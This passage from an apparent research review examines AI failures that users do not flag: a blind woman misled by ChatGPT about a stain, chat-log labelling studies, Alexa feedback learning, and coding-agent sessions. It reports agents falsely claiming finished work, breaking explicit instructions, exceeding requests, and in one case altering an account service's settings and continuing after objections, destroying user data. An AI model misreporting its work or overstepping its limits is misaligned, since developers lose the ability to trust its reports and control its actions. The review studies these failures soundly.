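Some users can't easily check an answer against the facts. For *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues filmed a blind woman they call Laura, who had spilled liquid on her bed and didn't know whether it had left a stain. She pointed her phone's camera at the blanket and asked ChatGPT's voice mode. When she moved the phone closer, it told her the area "still looks clean" and that she was "good to go". She shifted the camera, pushed some clothes aside, asked again and held the phone still. She went through this cycle four times. ChatGPT never suggested where to point the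 camera, and it didn't find the stain.

Laura then used Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. The volunteer, Morgan, didn't see a stain at first either, so she tried to get a better view. She asked Laura to back up, then to touch the camera and put her hand on the bed directly beneath it, so that both of them knew which spot they were talking about. Morgan had Laura move her hand to the right, then said "right there". Laura scratched at the blanket under her fingers, and Morgan confirmed that there was a little spot.

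ChatGPT would say "Still looks clean" if the blanket were clean, but also if a stain were out of view or too faint for it to detect. Similarly, "Alarm set for seven" doesn't reveal whether the alarm is set for the wrong half of the day. A sighted person could check the blanket by glancing at the bed. Laura kept asking because she remembered the spill, but on a routine check before visitors arrived, the first answer would have given her no reason to continue. ChatGPT could have helped by saying how much of the blanket it could see, and how well.

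This comparison covers only one person and two short recordings, so it can't show how often such answers mislead people. Newer models may also detect fainter stains. But part of the difference came from the software that controls when ChatGPT speaks. ChatGPT responded only after Laura spoke, while Morgan could speak up as soon as Laura's hand came into view.

User satisfaction is weak evidence that an assistant's answers are right. Rudaz and colleagues cite a two-week diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, in which 20 blind and low-vision people used an app that describes what the camera shows. They were generally satisfied, although some descriptions were wrong or misleading. Someone who can't detect such mistakes has less reason to lose trust in the app. As the participants' trust grew, they began to use it for more serious tasks, such as inspecting medical records.

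### What a transcript can show about awareness

Jefferson at first thought that Sara, the listener in her example, couldn't have known that Claire had named the wrong day. She then noticed that the class was Sara's own. The transcript shows that Sara had the information to catch the mistake, but not whether she used it, because "Mm hm" sounds much the same from someone who has spotted an error as from someone who is barely listening. Jefferson suggests that listeners in such cases may have stopped paying close attention, and Sara had been saying little for some time.

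What people say afterwards is better evidence, but it can mislead too. Jefferson was in the back of a car when her grandmother Clara told her mother Bess, who was driving, "I thought you weren't going to stop at that green light." After a pause, Clara changed it to "red light". "Red light. That's right," said Bess, as though she had been waiting for the correction. Jefferson points out that Bess may just have been silently fuming about the criticism.

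When someone is alone with a device, there may be no reply to analyse. For *Doing Virtual Companionship with Alexa*, Hall, Albert and Peel (2024) filmed Annabelle, a woman with dementia who lives by herself with an Echo. She complains about the device partly to it and partly to herself. Conversation analysts usually check their reading of a turn against the next speaker's response, but nobody responds when she talks to herself, so Hall and colleagues had to infer from details such as a missing wake word that she wasn't addressing Alexa. The complaints she makes to herself are good evidence that she has noticed trouble, but a log of requests to Alexa would leave them out.

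The copier's users left more evidence because they worked in pairs. A person working alone would have had no one to ask whether the copier had made four copies of the first page, and the machine's record would have shown an ordinary job up to that point. Researchers can ask people afterwards what they noticed, but the false reports of crossed chats suggest that the question may prompt them to report something they hadn't noticed.

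A transcript, combined with outside evidence of what the user meant, can show that a reply was wrong and that the user did not object. A later correction shows that the user had noticed the error by then, but not when. If the user never reacts, a reader can't tell from the transcript whether the user missed the error or saw it and decided that correcting it wasn't worth the trouble. The 125 disruptive errors that the older adults in Baltimore neither reacted to nor tried to correct may include both cases.

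## Counting unflagged failures in chat logs

Researchers can count unflagged failures without knowing whether each silent user noticed the problem. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and found at least one failure in 62,557. Users gave no overt sign of a problem in 49,368 of these (79%), flagged the failure in 7,632 (12%), and flagged one problem but not another in the other 5,557 (9%).

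By contrast, the older adults in Baltimore left only about 20% of disruptive errors unflagged. Part of the gap arises because someone whose radio station doesn't start knows at once that the request failed, while someone who gets a fluent page of text may have to check it to find out. Another part comes from how Potts and Sudhof counted.

### How language models labelled the conversations

The sample contains English-language chats from April 2023 to May 2024, when the models behind WildChat were mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof left out immediate refusals and anything WildChat's own labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. They began by reading conversations themselves, but checking even one could take extensive research, for instance when the user wanted help with complex code. So they supervised language models that did the labelling in two stages:

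1. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) read each conversation and tagged it with signals from a fixed list. Fifty signals concern the assistant, such as contradicting itself, and 13 concern the user, such as repeating a request.
2. A model received a short report of these tags, including where the three had disagreed, but not the conversation itself. From the report it decided whether the conversation had failed, whether the user had flagged the failure, and what type of failure it was. The published counts use Opus 4.6 for this stage.

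A user could flag a failure without complaining. Restating the original request counted, as did a pointed request for clarification.

### The main types

Three types were by far the most common, and each of them alone outnumbered the flagged failures. One conversation could belong to several types.

The most common unflagged failure was the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing although the assistant hasn't met their need. The second most common was the "silent mismatch", a plausible answer to the wrong question. For example, a user might ask how to cancel a gym membership and get clear instructions for pausing one. The instructions may be correct, and the conversation may sound fine. In the "confidence trap", the assistant states something false without hedging and the user accepts it. Potts and Sudhof note that these answers often include real-sounding sources and precise details,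 which make them look more reliable.

Most of the less common types can occur only in longer conversations. The assistant may drift from the user's goal, repeat the same output despite corrections, contradict itself without saying so, or recover only partly from an error. An eighth category, for failures that fit none of the other seven, contains just 10 conversations. Potts and Sudhof take this as a sign that their types cover nearly all failures, but they had instructed the model to use the eighth category sparingly and to prefer a specific type if one fitted even partially.

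Flagged failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and often have the expertise to object, while silent mismatches were associated with creative writing. A subject may therefore draw few complaints only because its errors are hard to spot.

### Conversations with a single message

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the log can't contain a complaint about the answer, even if the user was unhappy with it. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures that went unflagged fell from 79% to 50%.

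By two rough estimates from Potts and Sudhof's figures, most of the unflagged failures were in chats where the person sent only one message. The first estimate assumes that half the failures in longer conversations were unflagged. The 13,189 flagged and mixed cases would then be the other half, leaving about 36,000 failures in single-message chats, or 73% of all the unflagged ones. The second estimate takes the 41.7% failure rate they report for a separate sample of single-message chats and applies it to the full set. This gives about 26,000 failures, or 53% of the unflagged ones. The two estimates should be closer than this, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

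Some of those people surely left because the answer was no use. Others read a good enough answer and closed the window, which leaves the same trace. Under Potts and Sudhof's definition of a walkaway, the labeller must judge whether the user's goal was still unmet, which was very hard for the models. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the conversations directly, they agreed on whether one was a walkaway only 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). When both read the same report of tags instead, they agreed 91% of the time. The report made their decisions more consistent, but it couldn't show why someone had left.

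WildChat's conversations are also unusually short. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they average 2.6 turns, compared with 6 in another collection of ChatGPT conversations, and that nearly 95% of WildChat's users appear in only one conversation. In a larger release of WildChat, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found 145,547 copies of one template for getting prompts to paste into Midjourney, an image generator. A person who has copied the prompt has no reason to reply.

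So 79% is probably too high for ordinary chat use. The 50% figure for longer conversations is a better starting point, though it leaves out people who gave up after one bad answer.

### Newer models

Because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are out of date, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 single-message requests from their WildChat sample: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the new ones. Most of the remaining failures were again unflagged, and the three main types were still the most common.

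The fall in failures is large and fits the well-known improvement in models, although Opus 4.6 was judging its own answers along with the others. The finding about flagging doesn't show whether people flag a larger or smaller share of failures with newer models, because no user ever saw the new answers and so nobody could have objected to them. Nobody could have walked away from them either, yet "walkaway" remained one of the most common labels.

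Going by the tags, Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without a needed clarification in 21.7% of its answers, compared with 39.5% of the original answers, and made an unstated assumption in 10.0%, compared with 15.8%. But it gave more than the user had asked for in 27.9%, up from 17.2%. The labelling models agreed poorly on all three tags (kappas between 0.10 and 0.21), so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain.

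*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict Potts and Sudhof's finding that users stay silent about four-fifths of failures. The study used Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis tool to examine 249,834 conversations with recent models on the Claude.ai website in April and May 2026, and found friction in 49.7% of them. In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users did something about it, such as correcting the assistant, supplying missing material or asking a question.

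The two studies counted different things. Shao and colleagues define friction as anything that impedes or slows the user's progress, including a vague request or a round of clarification. Accepting a false answer and moving on doesn't slow the conversation, so their count probably misses many of the failures that Potts and Sudhof were looking for. It also includes many events that aren't failures of the assistant. Shao and colleagues attribute only 38.6% of the friction to the model alone and 42.0% to a combination of causes, typically a vague request that the model then misread.

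The researchers also checked each type of label on only 10 WildChat conversations, comparing a model's decisions with their own. The decisions matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the model's instructions until the match reached 100% on those same 10 conversations. That match is little evidence that the labels are accurate for the other quarter of a million.

### How reliable the labels are

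Potts and Sudhof report that their two labelling models agreed 94% of the time on whether a conversation had failed and whether the user had flagged it. This figure is an average over four yes-or-no decisions, one for each possible label (no failure, flagged, unflagged and mixed), so models that choose different labels for a conversation still count as agreeing on the two labels that neither chose. The agreement rates for each label imply that the models chose different labels for about 12% of conversations. When the models read the conversations instead of the shared report, they chose different labels for about 28%.

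Agreement between two models also doesn't show that either is right, especially when both rely on the same report. If the first stage missed a factual error, the second stage could not find it. The models that wrote the tags agreed only moderately about factual errors (a kappa of 0.49) and better about whether the user had corrected the assistant (0.70). That makes sense, since a correction appears in the text, while a factual error may take research to find. The count of flagged failures is therefore likely to be more reliable than the count of all failures.

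Human judgements aren't a reliable standard either. Hicke and Tomlinson independently labelled 300 WildChat conversations as completing the user's task, partly completing it or not completing it. They agreed on only 62% (a kappa of 0.25), and GPT-4o-mini agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%. They had chosen many rare and difficult cases, and estimate that agreement with the model would be 72% and 81% on a typical mix of conversations. Much of their disagreement was over conversations with no definite task, such as when someone writes "Hi", gets a greeting back and leaves.

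The number of failures found depends heavily on the question asked. Among occasional WildChat users, GPT-4o-mini judged 94% of text-writing tasks and 86% of simple factual lookups complete. Opus 4.6 found some kind of failure in 63% of conversations from the same collection. Both results could be roughly right, because an answer can complete a task and still contain an error.

In other studies, agreement between models and people varied widely. Human reviewers agreed with models' labels of chatbot failures in about 75% of cases in *Mind the Goal* (2025), and manual review agreed with a model's satisfaction scores for coding chats in over 87% of cases in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025). In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people judged which of two dialogues a user would find more satisfying. They agreed with model judges 59% of the time and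 with each other only 47% of the time. Even when a model agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, it can therefore remain very unclear what the user felt.

Models tend to do best on the cases that people find easy. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn, and model judges matched the most common label more often when more of the five had chosen it. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. Reviewers can use disagreement among labellers to find conversations that need a closer look, but not to find errors that all the labellers missed.

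### Rewording and repetition as evidence

Long before companies had language models to read their logs, they needed ways to find failures that users didn't report. One way was to treat a second attempt as evidence that the first had failed. When Alexa couldn't find a band called "maj and dragons", some customers gave up, but others tried again with "play imagine dragons". Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019) describe how Amazon used these second attempts in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*.

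Their system pooled three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers. It grouped requests into a session if they came from the same customer and device with no more than 45 seconds between them. For each request, it estimated how likely customers were to move on to a particular rewording, then multiplied this by the chance that a session ended successfully after that rewording. If the result was higher than the original request's chance of success, the rewording became a candidate. Alexa could then substitute it, without asking, whenever a later customer made the original request. In live tests, this reduced the rate of defective requests by more than 30%. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) reports reductions of up to 31% from a later version that Amazon used in 11 locales.

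The method depends on knowing which sessions succeeded. Ponnusamy and colleagues counted a session as a failure if the customer cut Alexa off, for example with "stop", or gave up after Alexa couldn't handle the request. They counted every other session as a success, including any in which Alexa played the wrong song and the customer let it play. The system could learn from customers who persisted, but it treated an unflagged failure as evidence that the original request had worked.

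Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, list more signals available to Amazon, including customers interrupting an answer, abandoning the exchange, starting the next turn with "no" or "I said", or rewording the request, as well as Alexa's own apologies and silences. If a customer reworded a failed request and the new version worked, the system applied the second request's interpretation to the first, on the assumption that both meant the same thing. Engineers could then retrain Alexa on the corrected example without paying anyone to label it. In a comparison of 2,000 requests, the retrained system chose a better interpretation for 367 and a worse one for 196, so about a third of the clear changes were for the worse.

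In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled praise and four kinds of negative feedback in 109 logged conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection in which people compare models. The negative kinds were rewording a request, saying that the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it had left out. More than half the later user messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

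Software was much worse than people at identifying this feedback. On the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of the messages it picked out contained any. It would therefore report about 59 messages for every 100 that had feedback. Newer models should do better, but a complaint rate from such a tool can be far from the true rate even when users do voice their complaints.

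Praise can be a misleading sign of success. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request that it should have refused. Training an assistant simply to get more of a favourable signal is also risky. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), a chatbot tuned to produce messages that got a reply became the most controversial of the versions tested, possibly because people are more likely to reply when provoked.

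Indirect signals appear more often than ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed about 36,000 messages from 372 Google developers to a coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns, but a model detected positive or negative feeling in about 8% of their messages, nearly all of it negative. The model's labels matched human labels in 75% of a checked sample. About a third of the conversations contained only one message from the developer, so there was no later message to analyse.

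Many users who are unhappy with an answer say nothing that shows it. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually good test of this because the users themselves had marked which ChatGPT answers dissatisfied them. The researchers gave models the message that followed each answer and asked whether the user had been dissatisfied. Users had been dissatisfied in 17.8% of cases, so random guessing would score 17.8% on the study's measure, which rewards a model for ranking those cases above the rest. GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and the best method scored about 33%. The exact scores are uncertain because the study had only 107 conversations, but they were far below the 100% that a perfect detector would score. Some methods did better when they compared a message with the user's previous one. For instance, "SHORTER" looks like a bare instruction unless the reader knows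 that the user had just asked for an Instagram bio.

### Why complaints can't measure failures

Every signal of this kind depends on a user who reacts. Suppose f is the share of conversations that fail and v is the share of those failures that users flag. If users complain only about real failures, the complaint rate is:

complaint rate = f × v

A company that sees only complaints can't work out f or v separately. If a system fails in 40% of conversations and users flag 10% of the failures, its complaint rate is 4%. A system that fails in 10% of conversations, a quarter as often, has the same complaint rate if users flag 40% of the failures.

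The same problem affects comparisons over time. If complaints fall by half after a company replaces its model, the new model may be making half as many errors, or it may be making just as many but phrasing them so well that users catch only half as many as before.

An audit can separate the two quantities. Reviewers draw a random sample from all conversations, with or without a complaint, and check each one for failure. The table shows what they would expect to find in a sample of 400.

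| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (f) | 40% | 10% |
| Share of failures flagged (v) | 10% | 40% |
| Complaint rate (f × v) | 4% | 4% |
| Complaints in the sample | 16 | 16 |
| Failures the audit finds | 160 | 40 |
| Failures without a complaint | 144 | 24 |

The sample has to include conversations without complaints, because these contain the 144 unflagged failures in System A and the 24 in System B. Reviewers who read only the complaints would find 16 genuine failures in each system and miss the difference between them. With 400 conversations, chance would typically move the estimated failure rate by up to about 5 percentage points for System A and 3 for System B, so the audit could easily distinguish the two rates. It would measure v less precisely for System B, to within about 15 points, because that estimate would rest on only 40 failures.

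These numbers assume that reviewers make no mistakes. Reviewer errors can distort the unflagged share in particular. Suppose the reviewers of System B catch 90% of real failures but also mark 10% of good conversations as failures. They find 36 of the 40 real failures and add 36 false ones, so the failure rate appears to be 18% instead of 10%. Users had no reason to complain about the 36 good conversations, so all 36 count as unflagged failures. The unflagged share then appears to be about 80% instead of 60%.

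Some of Potts and Sudhof's 79% could come from this effect. But labellers also miss real failures, including confident errors that they also classify as correct, which would make the unflagged share look too low. We can't tell which effect was larger without knowing how often their models made each kind of mistake. False alarms matter more as systems improve, because there are more good conversations to mislabel and fewer real failures to find.

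A company can correct for both kinds of mistake if it measures them. It can have people recheck a random part of the audit, including conversations that the model passed, using evidence from outside the transcript. They might run the code, look up the facts or ask users what they had wanted. If s is the share of real failures that the labeller catches and e is the share of good conversations that it wrongly marks as failures, then:

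f = (reported failure rate − e) ÷ (s − e)

For System B, this gives (18% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%), which is the true rate of 10%.

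## Corrections in recorded work sessions

Conversation analysts have published very few recordings of people using assistants at work. Mlynář and colleagues searched for studies up to December 2022, and only 11 of the 53 they found used recordings of exchanges that would have taken place without the researchers. Five used real telephone calls. The settings they list include homes, museums and shopping malls, but not offices. Later studies add some clinical calls and observations, but logs from programmers are by far the largest record of corrections at work.

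### Meetings, clinics and offices

In *More to Meetings*, McGregor and Tang (2017) examined whether a speech system could pick out useful tasks from a meeting without being given a command. They recorded nine meetings, listed tasks that such a system might have found, and asked the participants to review them. The participants rated the tasks low. This suggests that picking tasks out of group talk is hard, but the meetings had no working assistant, so the recordings contain no attempts to correct one.

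Hospitals in the United Kingdom use a voice system called Dora to phone patients after cataract surgery. Hazel, Brandt and colleagues (2026) analysed trial and test calls made with Dora in *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent*. Four of the six authors work for Ufonia, which develops Dora. The researchers know of few earlier studies that apply conversation analysis to voice systems built on language models. The two they cite used Google's publicity recordings, and others have questioned whether those recordings are authentic.

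Patients gave an earlier version of Dora very short answers. When asked how they were feeling, one patient waited 1.4 seconds and said "good". With later versions, patients more often thanked Dora or added something, as in "okay. apart from dry eyes?" That reply leaves unclear whether the dry eyes are a symptom to record or a passing remark. Fuller answers give a system more information, but also more that it can misinterpret. Hazel and colleagues were studying empathy, so they did not examine how Dora interpreted such answers.

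Some doctors use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. One doctor in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* tells the scribe "Please fix gender" when it gets the gender wrong, but usually makes other corrections directly in the patient's record. Doctors interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described correcting more serious mistakes by hand, such as a draft that listed a spouse's transplant history as the patient's. A log of what these doctors told the scribe would therefore contain few of their corrections.

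Other researchers have observed work with language models less closely. *Configuration Work* (2025) draws on 30 hours of group meetings and 600 conversations with language models, and finds that people have to put in practical effort to make a general system usable in their own job. As an ethnography, it describes working practices rather than the order of individual turns. In *Vibe coding* (2025), Sarkar and Drosos analysed more than eight hours of video of programmers thinking aloud as they worked with AI. Thinking aloud reveals reasons that logs don't record, but people may complain more, or more politely, when they are explaining themselves than they would alone.

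### How researchers found corrections in coding logs

In a coding session, a developer types requests to an AI agent, which edits the project's files, runs commands and reports back. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 such sessions from 1,639 projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. About 12,200 took place in a code editor and 8,300 at the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks. The developers had either published their chat histories or agreed to public logging.

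Tang and colleagues use "misalignment" for a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. This is narrower than the word's usual meaning in AI safety, since it requires a complaint and says nothing about an agent's goals. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to find and describe the episodes in three stages:

1. The model read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may only make sense next to an instruction in turn 3. It recorded each episode with quotations and turn numbers.
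2. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported each record. It kept 16,118 of 29,896 (54%).
3. It labelled each remaining episode by form, cause, damage and resolution.

In about 39% of the records that the second pass rejected, the first pass had flagged something the developer had not objected to. In another 36%, it had flagged the agent for not doing something that the agent might have done outside the log.

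Two people then read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% genuine. They also reread 30 sessions to look for missed episodes and gave the system an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness. The labels are less certain. In a sample, GPT-5.4 matched the agreed human labels 84% of the time on the form of the misalignment, 72% on its cause and 64% on the severity of the damage.

The table gives the seven forms. The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes had more than one.

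| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turned a minimal change to one database column into a full migration procedure |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Built a page that scrolls without end for someone who wanted numbered or "next" pages |
| Reported its own work wrongly | 22.6% | Confirmed that a feature was complete when the database lacked a column it needed |
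| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the year 1961 where the existing code gives 1936 |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Denied that the project contained the files named in an error message |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed the shape of a set of slides when asked a question about it |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | Joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's system did not accept |

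The most common form is often not a misunderstanding. For example, agents ignored requests to reuse an existing to-do list or to mark tasks as done only after the developer approved them. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of these episodes to a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. They used that label for whatever their other causes did not cover, so it does little to explain why the failures happened.

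Assistants broke instructions in 49% of command-line episodes and 32% of editor episodes. They wrote faulty code in 8% of command-line episodes and 23% of editor episodes. Command-line and editor users also used different agents for different tasks, so the setting may not be the cause of these differences.

### A plausible reading of an incomplete request

In 44% of the episodes where an agent misread the developer's intent, the developer had left out something important. One developer working on a page of popular memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed to add pagination and mentioned that it would make the page scrollable. It then built an infinite scroll, in which more items load as the reader scrolls down.

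The developer then asked, "how do i navigate to the next page!?" The agent explained that the page already had "infinite scroll pagination", so the developer didn't need to change pages by hand.

"Pagination" can cover both designs, so the agent's first reply sounded like agreement. The word "scrollable" was the only clue that the agent meant a different design, and the developer either missed it or did not see what it implied. The developer's question then revealed the mismatch, but it was phrased as a request for help, so the agent answered it as one and defended what it had built. A third-position repair, such as "No, I meant separate pages", would have been harder to misread.

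Another developer asked, "why is slide 2 showing landscape". People often ask "why" about something they want changed, so the agent treated the question as a request, set the slides to a squarer format, and reported the problem fixed. The developer replied, "i want the whole presentation 16:9 landscape." This is a third-position repair reduced to its last component, the clarification of what the speaker meant, so a search for "No, I meant" would miss it.

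The agent could have explained why slide 2 looked different without editing anything, and the developer could then have asked for a change. Instead, the developer had an unwanted edit to reverse and still had no explanation. In the pagination case, a short question about page buttons would have cleared up the misunderstanding before the agent wrote any code.

### False reports of success

A developer asked an agent to recheck every item in "task 211" and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that it had reviewed the documents and code, run checks, and found all ten parts in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got a database error because the "extra_ips" column did not exist.

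This developer had asked for verification, as careful users should. But the answer came from the same agent that may have made the mistake, and it would have read the same if the feature had worked. Only using the feature exposed the error. Suchman's photocopier users faced a similar problem with the message about finished copies.

False reports also make later repair harder. A developer who believes a feature is complete starts on the next one, and by the time the error appears, the agent may have changed many other files. The developer then has to find which change caused the error, and may suspect the most recent one first. In 28% of the episodes with a false report, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, typically by claiming to have met a condition it had not met.

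Researchers who rely on logs can be misled in the same way. If the agent says it has fixed a problem and the developer stops writing, a reader of the transcript may label the problem as solved. Checking that label against human readers' judgments doesn't remove the error, because they see the same claim.

How common such reports are depends heavily on the definition. The 22.6% that Tang and colleagues found amounts to about 3,600 episodes, in at most 18% of the sessions. The research organisation Transluce found overselling of success in 1.8% of an overlapping collection. Tang and colleagues counted any claim of completion that the developer's next message contradicted, even if the agent had simply not checked.

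Over the 15 months to April 2026, episodes became less frequent per developer message, but false reports and broken instructions made up a growing share of them. This doesn't mean that agents made more false reports than before. The share of broken instructions rose clearly both in editors and at the command line, but the rise in the share of false reports was not statistically significant in either setting alone. Some of the overall rise in that share may therefore come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where false reports are more common.

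### Who puts the trouble right

A resolution is visible in only 1,504 of the 16,118 episodes (9.33%). In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. Developers took over the work in 5.52%, and agents corrected themselves in 2.99% (45 episodes).

Tang and colleagues label the outcomes of the other 90.67% unknown, because developers usually send their next request without saying that the problem has gone away, and some fix the code by hand.

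The 91.49% figure covers only episodes in which the developer objected and the log shows how the episode ended. In those episodes, the agent usually did the repair. The collection would rarely include cases where an agent noticed its mistake and fixed it first, so the figure doesn't measure what share of all their mistakes agents catch on their own.

Agents corrected themselves most often after running a faulty command, in about a fifth of the resolved cases. The system returns an error message at once, so the agent doesn't need the developer to point out the mistake. Developers took over most often when an agent had gone beyond the request, perhaps because clicking "undo" is easier than describing which changes to remove.

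In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was lost time or trust, and another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password, and the agent changed the settings of the service that held their accounts. The developer objected loudly, with a lot of swearing, and said the change had destroyed existing user data. After that objection, the agent made more changes, and in the next message the developer reported that these would have deleted the accounts again. The agent then wrote that it needed to stop touching that configuration entirely.

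### Interruptions, pushback and surviving code

Chat logs can't show which code developers kept. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore links each session to the commit, the saved version of the code that the developer finally adopted. Its September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, who wrote more than 229,000 messages. Tang and colleagues included an earlier, much smaller release in their data.

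In one session, a developer asks for an update to the README, the file that introduces a project to new readers. The agent starts running installation commands. The developer interrupts and repeats the request word for word.

The developer could see the commands as they ran and so could stop the agent before it finished, which isn't possible when a reply arrives complete. Sending the same words again implies that the developer saw nothing wrong with them, but it doesn't identify what the agent got wrong. The agent may have misread the request, or it may have been testing the installation steps before describing them, in which case the developer objected only to its method. "Just edit the file, don't install anything" would have addressed both possibilities.

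Developers interrupted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent and the most common one in the collection, in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back after it had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. In total, developers interrupted or pushed back in 50.2% of turns, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%.

Developers often interrupted at the end of planning. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it changes any files. The step that ends planning makes up 0.1% of all the agents' actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Developers can see from a plan how the agent has understood the request while a misunderstanding is still easy to correct, much as "b b intro, right?" let Emma Kent stop the wrong music.

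The pushback figure of 45.7% is much higher than the count by Tang and colleagues, who found only about 5 episodes for every 100 developer messages at the command line. Differences in method help explain the gap. Tang and colleagues can combine a run of complaints into one episode, and they discarded nearly half of their candidates for lack of evidence. Baumann and colleagues count every message separately and include changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", which can happen without any mistake. They also told the labelling model to favour the pushback label when it was unsure about a message that contained words like "wrong" or "undo".

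That model was small, chosen partly for its low cost, and it agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases. Two people labelling independently agreed in 94% of cases. So the true share could be far from 46%, and neither rate measures only misunderstandings.

Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit, up from 44.3% in the April release. Developers left out most of the rest, and agents overwrote some of it, typically after a complaint. The rise may reflect better agents, but the projects and the mix of agents also changed between releases. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 of the deleted passages did not reappear in any form, so few of the deletions were code that developers had only moved or reworded.

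Code can survive without being correct. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the developer also wrote some. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could reflect better code or less careful checking.

### Trouble that users cannot put into words

To correct an agent, a developer has to say what is wrong in a way the agent can use. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, studied how people do this in 18 published accounts of working with AI, 13 of them about building software. Zimin, a development manager who wrote one of the accounts, had also published his complete log of 195 prompts.

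In Zimin's program, a selected list item became deselected when he used the panel next to the list. He sent nine messages in a row about this. Seven briefly reported that it still didn't work, one described exactly when the selection disappeared, and the last reported that the problem was solved. The useful description came three turns before the end, and the message just before the solution contained nothing new, so Sato does not attribute the fix to the description. In another run of eleven messages, nine were almost identical reports of failure.

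Even though Zimin works in software, he seems to have run out of anything more precise to say than "Still not working", which is hardly more specific than "Huh?". He could see the symptom on the screen, but the cause was in code the agent had written. Unlike a speaker correcting their own words, he had to start a repair on a long piece of work he had not produced.

People who can't read code have even fewer options. Sajor, who has a background in graphic design, pasted error messages back into the tool because she could not use its explanations. Developer friends reviewed her code. When they suggested descriptive class names, she could pass this on as an instruction, and the tool made the change. But when they commented that the styling was "inlined", she had to judge what was wrong, and she couldn't tell whether the problem lay in the code or in how she had uploaded it.

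Another beginner, Colban, asked for an email service. The tool added it, along with a second login system that conflicted with the existing one. She could not read the code well enough to find this trouble source, which she needed to do before she could word a correction. The conflict led to the first of three complete rebuilds.

Sato finds that corrections tended to work when they stated a condition that the result could meet or fail. Guilizzoni, founder of a design-tool company, wrote six prompts without getting the screen he wanted. He then attached a wireframe, a simple drawing of the layout, and got a satisfactory result within two more attempts. But pictures are not the deciding factor. Valko, who had little development experience, fixed a persistent fault by asking for a test along with the repair. In another case, a picture of a game board did not help because it showed the state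 of the game but not what should change.

A correction that works may still not last. Elgali told his agent to store money as whole numbers. It did, but a later version dropped the rule. Sato tested one possible explanation, that an unrelated request makes the assistant drop the rule. He gave Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 a similar rule, made an unrelated request and inspected the code. The rule survived in all 15 trials that he could judge. This suggests that another request alone is not enough to cause the loss, but the programs had only about 40 to 100 lines and each trial included only one unrelated request, so the test doesn't rule out such losses in large projects.

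The evidence on users who can't act on a correction is thin. Sato counts only two confirmed cases, Sajor's friends and Colban's unreadable code, and both rest on accounts written afterwards. The people who judged which corrections were checkable could also have been biased, because they could read how each attempt turned out. Zimin's log is stronger evidence because he made it during the work, but it covers only one person.

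### Failures that drew no pushback

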